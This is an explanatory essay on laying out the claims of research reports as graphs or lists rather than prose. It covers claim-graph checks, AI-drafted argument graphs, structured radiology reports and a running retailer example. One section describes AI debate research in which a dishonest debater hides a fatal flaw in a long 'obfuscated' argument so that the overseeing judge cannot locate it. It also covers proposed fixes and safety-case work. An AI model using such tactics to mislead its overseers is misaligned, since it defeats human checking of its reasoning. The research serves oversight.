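Some faults are visible in the pattern of links, whatever the claims are about. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" beside each paper, a graph of its claims, evidence and assumptions. About a dozen automatic rules look for suspicious patterns, including these:

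- The author has marked a claim as supported, but nothing supports it.
- The support runs in a circle.
- A supported claim rests on something that has no grounds itself.

Circular reasoning can be hard to notice in prose, but a program can find it immediately in a graph of the claims. The retailer's report could defend [e] by citing July's returns as proof that thin boxes protect goods less, then use [e] to explain those same returns. If the two arguments were on different pages, each might look reasonable.

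A blueprint also has a special node for premises that support a conclusion only when taken together. The paper's own argument needs one. It concludes that the filters science relies on have weakened, based on three premises: producing a plausible paper used to take a lot of effort, it now takes far less, and checking one hasn't become easier to the same degree. The premises of (d) would also go into such a node. Authors can misuse these nodes by filling one with a paragraph that contains a weak step.

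The rules only give warnings, because a program can detect the pattern but can't judge the content, such as whether [f] is true. A reviewer who knew about the return period could attach it to (d) as a "risk", and the author would then have to answer it or withdraw the claim's "supported" status. As the paper acknowledges, the hypothesis that blueprints reduce the work of checking is still untested.

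Engineers already record arguments in a similar way. An assurance case sets out the claims, reasoning and evidence that a safety-critical system, such as railway signalling, is safe enough to use. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, adapts the idea to official decisions that an AI model helps to draft, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The model proposes an argument, and a program with fixed rules admits it to the record only if it passes five checks:

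- Every claim has evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
- The evidence comes from authorised sources.
- Every step that the procedure requires is present.
- No claims directly conflict, unless the graph shows the conflict openly.
- The record identifies the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

These checks block an argument rather than just warn about it, so an agent couldn't add a claim with no evidence. But the first check tests only whether evidence is attached, so (d) would pass if the agent linked it to the orders table. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and properties that follow from its rules, not with an experiment.

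A safety argument can be laid out formally and still be unsound. In 2006 William Greenwell and co-authors published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on a survey of real arguments. A fallacious step with evidence attached would pass all five of Moghaddam's checks if it didn't openly conflict with another claim.

### Links that the author never made

Reports rarely come with a graph linking their claims, so a model usually has to reconstruct one from the prose. In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues label these links as reconstructed and tell the model not to link claims just because they are close together. The same model then compares two reports using the graphs and the original passages, with a warning that the links may be wrong.

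CompareDR agreed with a human reviewer's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports (86.25%). It agreed on 67 when short summaries linked to the passages replaced the graphs, and a model that read both reports in full also agreed on 67. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance, so the test provides little evidence that graphs improve the judgement, although they may make it easier to trace. The test also doesn't measure how many of the extracted links were right.

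Models can invent links, as GPT-4o did in its dependency graphs for biographies. An extra link is a fairly safe mistake in a filter, since it can only cause more deletions, but it is worse for a reader. If a model wrongly recorded (c) as a necessary premise of (d), a reader who found a fault in the screenshot might reject (d) for a reason that has little to do with it.

The correct graph is also hard to define. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared the reasoning of models and human fact-checkers on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real study. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn every explanation into a graph that leads from the study's findings, through one or more premises, to a type of fallacy. They counted a model's line of reasoning as a match if it named the same fallacy as the expert's and the other parts had similar meanings. They also accepted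 reasoning that differed from the expert's if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it.

| Model | Rejected the claim after reading the study | Rejected the claim from memory | Reasoning that matched the expert's | Reasoning accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 85% | 19% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 77% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 82% | 10% | 80% |

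The last two columns cover only explanations that rejected the claim. Most of the accepted reasoning differed from the expert's. In one case, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalisation. The model made the same objection and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, and the researchers accepted this second objection too. A checker that compared an inference with a single reference answer would therefore reject a lot of good reasoning.

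The acceptance rates are probably less reliable than they appear. The three models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency. One of the researchers, who knew which model had written what, rechecked the parts that had first seemed ungrounded and reversed many of those decisions. For Qwen3-32B, the share of reasoning that was grounded but different from the expert's rose from 50% to 81% as a result. The paper gives the effect of rechecking as 5 to 19 points, but its table shows 12 to 32.

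The first two columns show that a correct verdict can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. Every claim was false, and all three models rejected more of them when they hadn't seen the study. A model that tends to reject health claims in general would do well on this test without following any argument.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

All these methods assume someone can find the bad step once the steps are laid out. Research on AI debate has found cases where this assumption fails. In a debate, two AI systems argue over a question that is too complex for the human judge. They break it into smaller questions and follow their disagreement down to one the judge can settle.

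*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials of this method with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with many steps and a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that is known not to be prime. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$, and that it has none above $X$. At least one must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one was false could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of $X$, and factoring numbers of this size is extremely hard. So the honest debater can say only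 that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, but they could build similar arguments for every physics question they studied. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, some subclaims are false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

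Checking a sample of steps doesn't help much if a single flaw can invalidate the argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, checking 50 steps at random finds it 5% of the time. If the argument would fail only when at least 100 steps were flawed, the same check would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish only arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

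Banning long, fragile arguments would also rule out many honest ones. In two honest examples that Barnes and Christiano mapped, less than half of each argument took about 30 boxes to diagram. To decide for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

This can matter in a report even when nobody is dishonest. An agent could forecast a market by combining hundreds of individually plausible estimates and get an absurd total that no reader could trace to a particular mistake. Claim (d) is easier to check because it has only a few premises, and a reader can go through them all.

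One reply is to make debaters write out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead give the two debaters different roles. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims 50%. A prover who doesn't know which claim is false can't reliably say which probability is too low, so the prover gains no advantage from the obfuscated argument.

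Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from winning, using comparable computing effort. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. Long chains in which every step must hold are usually unstable. For example, 100 independent premises all hold about 90% of the time if each is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% of the time if each is 99% likely, and few judges could tell those two probabilities apart.

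The method therefore rejects some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 version corrects it. The proof is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how many true conclusions have a stable argument in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which applies the assurance-case format to AI systems, still lists obfuscated arguments as the main way its debate method could fail. It describes the new rules as promising but requires a proof that whichever method developers use works as intended.

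Stability is a useful aim for an ordinary report too. The argument for (d) fails if [f] is false. Separate evidence would make it more stable, such as tests in which goods broke more often in the thin box, or a rise in damage reports. The retailer would not need [f] if it shipped new orders in the old or the new box at random, because any other change would affect both groups alike. At return rates like those in June and July, the test would need about 4,800 orders with each box, or a little over two months of sales, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

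## What does a reader lose when a report is cut into claims?

Suppose the retailer's agent learns about the longer return period and rewrites its report. The manager has asked whether to go back to the old box, and the new version reads:

> I recommend not going back to the old box yet. Returns rose after the switch, from 4.0% in June to 5.2% in July, and the new box is 20% thinner, so it was the obvious explanation. But we also extended the return period from 14 days to 30 that week, and 54 of July's 234 returns came after day 14. Without those, July's rate is 4.0%, the same as June's. The longer return period therefore probably explains most of the rise, though we haven't yet checked the damage reports. The product page still showed the old box on 3 July, but that matters only for the first few days' orders.

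A splitter that keeps only statements with a figure, date or name, as some do, might turn this into:

- The product's new box is 20% thinner than the old one.
- Customers returned 4.0% of the product's June orders.
- Customers returned 5.2% of the product's July orders.
- The product page showed the old box on 3 July.
- The retailer extended its return period from 14 days to 30 in the week of 1 July.
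- Of the product's 234 July returns, 54 came after day 14.
- Without the returns after day 14, the product's July return rate is 4.0%.

Every item is true, so the list's factual precision is 100%, but it doesn't answer the manager's question. In the paragraph, the words "the obvious suspect. But" show that the agent considered the box and found a better explanation. In the list, the thinner box comes first and looks like the main finding. The list includes the 54 late returns but no longer shows that they were a test of the other explanation. The product page looks as important as everything else because the list omits the remark that limited it to a few days' orders. The list also omits "probably" and the warning about damage reports, so the manager can't tell how far to trust the answer or what to check next.

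A better splitter would restore the answer by keeping the recommendation, the hedged explanation and the unfinished check as separate claims. The manager would still have to work out which other claims support the answer, unless the list also recorded the links between them.

### Who needs the connecting words?

Psychologists call a text cohesive when its wording makes the connections between sentences explicit. In the 1990s Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and colleagues gave students more and less cohesive versions of the same text. They made a text more cohesive by replacing pronouns with nouns, adding words such as "because", and supplying background that the original left out. Readers who knew little about the topic understood the more cohesive version better, but those who knew more sometimes learned more from the less cohesive one, apparently because they had to work out the connections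 themselves.

McNamara's later work with college students narrowed the second finding. Only knowledgeable students with weaker reading skills benefited from the gaps, while skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the cohesive text. The effect is also unreliable. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, reports preliminary analyses in which prior knowledge had a large effect on comprehension but cohesion had no overall effect.

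None of these experiments used a list of claims. Decontextualisation makes a text more cohesive by naming the product in every claim instead of saying "it", while splitting makes it less cohesive by removing words like "but" and "therefore". A manager who remembers announcing the new return policy can probably put those words back, but a new finance director might not see why the list mentions day 14 at all. Students may learn more by filling such gaps, but the director is only reading to make a decision about a box.

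### One large error among many small truths

A flat list makes all its claims look equally important, and factual precision weights them equally. Suppose a report has 40 claims and only the recommendation is wrong. It scores 97.5%. Another 40-claim report makes the right recommendation but gets five unimportant dates wrong, so it scores 87.5%. The manager would be much better off with the second report.

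Weights can correct this. If $s_i$ is 1 when claim $i$ has support and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the claim's importance, then

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the recommendation has a weight of 20 and every other claim has a weight of 1, the first report scores 39 out of 59 (66%) and the second 54 out of 59 (92%).

The 20 is invented, and real weights are hard to justify. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* recommends either weighting claims or scoring only the key ones, but notes that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. Ranking the claims and lowering the weight by the same amount at each rank works only if each claim is more important than the next, which is seldom true. The paper's importance-sensitive measures were only moderately better than ordinary precision and recall.

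*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several models answer the same question. A program splits their answers into claims, merges the duplicates, and gives more weight to claims that appear in more answers. This is close to the 2004 method for scoring summaries, with models in place of human writers. In the retailer's case, the weights could be badly wrong. If five models explained the rise in returns and only one had found the announcement about the return period, the claim that changes the answer would get the lowest weight.

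*Beyond Precision* (2026) has a judge model rate each fact from 1 to 5 twice: for relevance to the question ($r$) and for how central it is to the topic ($s$). The importance of the fact is

$$\text{importance} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

The highest-ranked facts form a list of what a good answer should include. Suppose the question is whether the new box raised returns, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. A judge might give the return period 5 for relevance but only 2 for centrality, since the topic is a box, and give the box's thickness 4 for relevance and 5 for centrality. The thickness ranks higher, 0.875 to 0.625. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the return period ranks higher, 0.85 to 0.80, so the ranking can depend on a setting the reader never sees.

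A simpler test is whether the answer would change without the claim. *The Deliberative Illusion* uses roughly this test, calling a fact critical if leaving it out could change how people interpret an issue, which trade-offs they consider or what they decide. Even so, three annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.54 on which facts were critical, compared with 0.95 on whether an AI agent had kept to its assigned side in a discussion.

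### What happens when critical facts disappear

The discussions among AI agents in that study show what can happen when such facts are lost. GPT-5 split the background to 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into atomic facts and marked the critical ones. The researchers divided the facts among several agents, gave each a side, and had them discuss the issue for three rounds.

By the end, the groups had lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts, depending on the model, the kind of issue and who could talk to whom. Talking seems to have caused most of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts over three rounds without interaction and 68% when every agent heard all the others. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones.

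GPT-5 then judged whether the surviving facts would support a misleading account of the issue. They did in 31% of the dilemmas and 34% of the news stories after one round, and in 65% and 58% after three. The number of facts lost didn't fully explain the distortion, so it also mattered which facts were lost. For facts that every agent still mentioned, the rate of misleading accounts was around 90% or higher from the first round on. That figure is less informative, because the agents started with different facts and could have had few in common.

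The researchers also gave the group dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. Lost facts probably contributed, but agents can also mislead each other in other ways.

A complete list of claims loses no facts, so this is an argument only against shortening the list carelessly. A filter might delete the doubtful claims, a program might keep only the top ten, or a busy reader might stop after three. In the retailer's case, a reader who stopped after three would see only the thinner box and the two return rates.

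### The Columbia slide

Misplaced emphasis can also do harm. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers presented their analysis of the possible damage on PowerPoint slides. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted one of the slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information.

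The slide arranged 11 simple sentences in six levels. "Conservatism" in its title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", referred to the choice of test models, but it sounds as if the engineers had erred on the safe side in predicting the damage. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. By that estimate, the debris was 640 times larger than anything the damage model had been calibrated on (later analysis put it at 400 times). Tufte suggested the title should have said the models were irrelevant.

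The board thought a senior manager could easily read this slide without realising that it concerned a life-threatening situation. It criticised NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers. But this is one case, studied with hindsight, and the board blamed much more than the slide. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and a 40-minute briefing shrank to a three-minute item at the next level up.

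The slide had many levels of hierarchy, with the most important number at the bottom. A flat list would at least have given that number the same prominence as the rest. A paragraph could have buried it just as deeply, though a good one would have opened with it.

### The same findings as prose and as a template

Radiologists write up the same scans both in prose and in templates with fixed headings and phrases, which provides the most direct comparison of formats. The templates break up an argument much as a list of atomic claims with evidence links does, though the two formats aren't the same. According to *Radiology reporting*, the doctor who ordered a scan usually wants the relevant findings, a coherent opinion about their cause and, where appropriate, advice on further tests, but some radiologists instead supply lists of findings "without context or filtration".

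*Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT in prostate cancer* (Biechele, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) compared prose reports on 50 patients with template versions of the same reports. A urologist and a nuclear medicine physician rated both versions.

| Rating | Prose | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the main clinical question | 98% | 97% |
| Has enough information to choose between surgery and other treatment | 91% | 76% |
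| Has enough detail to plan surgery | 83% | 55% |
| Lacks some relevant information | 36% | 54% |
| Makes information easy to extract | 69% | 50% |

The meaning can shift, as it did in one published pair of conclusions about the same patient. The conclusion in prose was that the patient's lymph node tumours had shrunk markedly and no longer showed much of the protein that the scan detects. The template version was that the tumours showed the raised protein levels typical of cancer, followed by a statement that the levels had fallen. The contradiction probably arose because the software builds its sentences from ready-made phrases.

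The comparison favoured prose in several ways. The researchers made the templates from the finished prose, so the templates could lose information but hardly gain any. Two senior specialists had reviewed every prose report, and both raters worked at the hospital and were used to its style. Biechele and colleagues say the results count against this template, not templates in general.

Busch, Marka and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports*, got nearly the opposite result. They wrote five cancer reports in prose and had a language model rearrange them under headings. Radiologists checked that the content matched. On a nine-point scale, 66 doctors, technologists and medical students gave the prose an average of 6.0 for ease of finding information and the structured version 7.1, but rated the two about the same for readability. Everyone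 rated the prose first and the structured version at least four weeks later, so the order may have affected the ratings. The eight oncologists, who would act on such reports, showed no significant preference on any question, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Readers' ratings of a format are also a poor guide to their performance with it. *Free Text Versus Structured Format* (Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck, 2005) tested 16 medical students on 12 cases with ten questions each. The students strongly preferred structured reports, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy or speed. *Influence of radiology report format on reading time and comprehension* (Krupinski, Hall and colleagues, 2012) compared prose, findings grouped by organ, and findings ranked by clinical significance. Twenty doctors took about the same time and answered questions about equally well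 with all three formats, but the study used only three reports and could have missed a modest effect.

Some tests found an advantage for structured reports. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* describes a Dublin study, presented in 2017, in which readers of structured reports remembered the findings and the diagnosis better. In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment*, urologists found information more easily in structured reports but made much the same decisions with either format.

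These studies show that a poor template can lose details a doctor needs, while a good one makes it easier to look up information. They don't show that readers generally understand prose better.

### What a list can expose

Prose conveys the writer's judgment, even when that judgment is bad. The agent's first report ended with the emphatic but unjustified sentence "The thinner box therefore caused the rise". In the claim table, that sentence had no evidence of its own and was marked "undecided".

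Hartley, a psychologist at Keele University, found such gaps by accident when he and his colleagues rewrote 30 ordinary abstracts of research papers under headings such as "Aim", "Method" and "Results". Many of the originals read smoothly enough but left out sample sizes or the number of groups compared. The team nearly always had to go back to the article for the missing details, and sometimes found results there that conflicted with the abstract.

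A heading helps readers notice a gap only if someone thought to include that heading. The retailer's four claims would fill "Method" and "Results" without any mention of the return period. If there had been a heading for "Other changes in the same period", the agent would have had to look for such changes or leave the section visibly blank.

Structure also suits people who don't want the whole argument. A packaging engineer may need only the box's thickness and the notice that gives it. In Hartley's experiments, students searched structured abstracts faster than ordinary ones and made fewer errors. Hartley later pointed out weaknesses in such research in *Current findings from research on structured abstracts*. Many studies tested undergraduates, and researchers had often written the structured versions themselves. He also knew of no study that had tested complete articles with each kind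 of abstract, which matters here because a deep research report is more like an article than an abstract.

### Keeping the prose and the claims

An agent can combine prose with separate claims, much as hospitals and medical journals already mix prose with structured text. In *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine*, which reviews seven years at one institution, 51 doctors rated structured reports above prose and especially wanted the findings section to be structured, but they said some free text would always be necessary. EASE's *The structured abstracts* (2013) notes that JAMA had introduced a table of key findings in its abstracts.

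| Design | Tested with readers? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with links that open on demand | Yes | Patients checked summaries of medical notes faster and caught more errors |
| Prose with matched claims on display | Yes | PaperTrail's users found it less usable than ordinary links and edited about as much |
| Findings ranked by importance | Yes, on three reports | Krupinski and colleagues found no effect on speed or accuracy |
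| Structured findings with some free text | Opinions only | Doctors at one hospital want both |
| Prose with a table of key findings | In use at JAMA | EASE describes the aim, which is clarity, but no test |
| Claims ranked by how much the conclusion depends on them | Not as a display | DeepFact used a similar ranking to choose sentences for experts to check |
| A running record of caveats | No | *The Deliberative Illusion* proposes it for groups of agents |

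Links that open on demand have the best evidence and leave the paragraph intact, but they let readers wander. In research on hypertext, people who knew little about a topic learned more when they chose each section because it followed from the last one. People who knew somewhat more did equally well by following their interests. So a reader new to the subject would probably do better to finish the paragraph before opening any links.

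For the retailer, the agent could put a short table under its paragraph, with the claims that matter most at the top:

| Claim | Evidence | If this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of July's 234 returns, 54 came after day 14. | Query on the orders table | The return period may not explain the rise, and the box is a suspect again. |
| The return rate rose from 4.0% to 5.2%. | Query on the orders table | There may be no rise to explain. |
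| The agent hasn't checked the damage reports. | The agent's log | The missing evidence may already exist. |
| The new box is 20% thinner. | Supplier's notice | The advice stays the same. |

No one seems to have tested a table like this with readers. To fill in the last column, the agent has to make one more judgment per claim, and that judgment can also be wrong. But a manager with time to check only one row could see which one to open and safely leave the supplier's notice for later.
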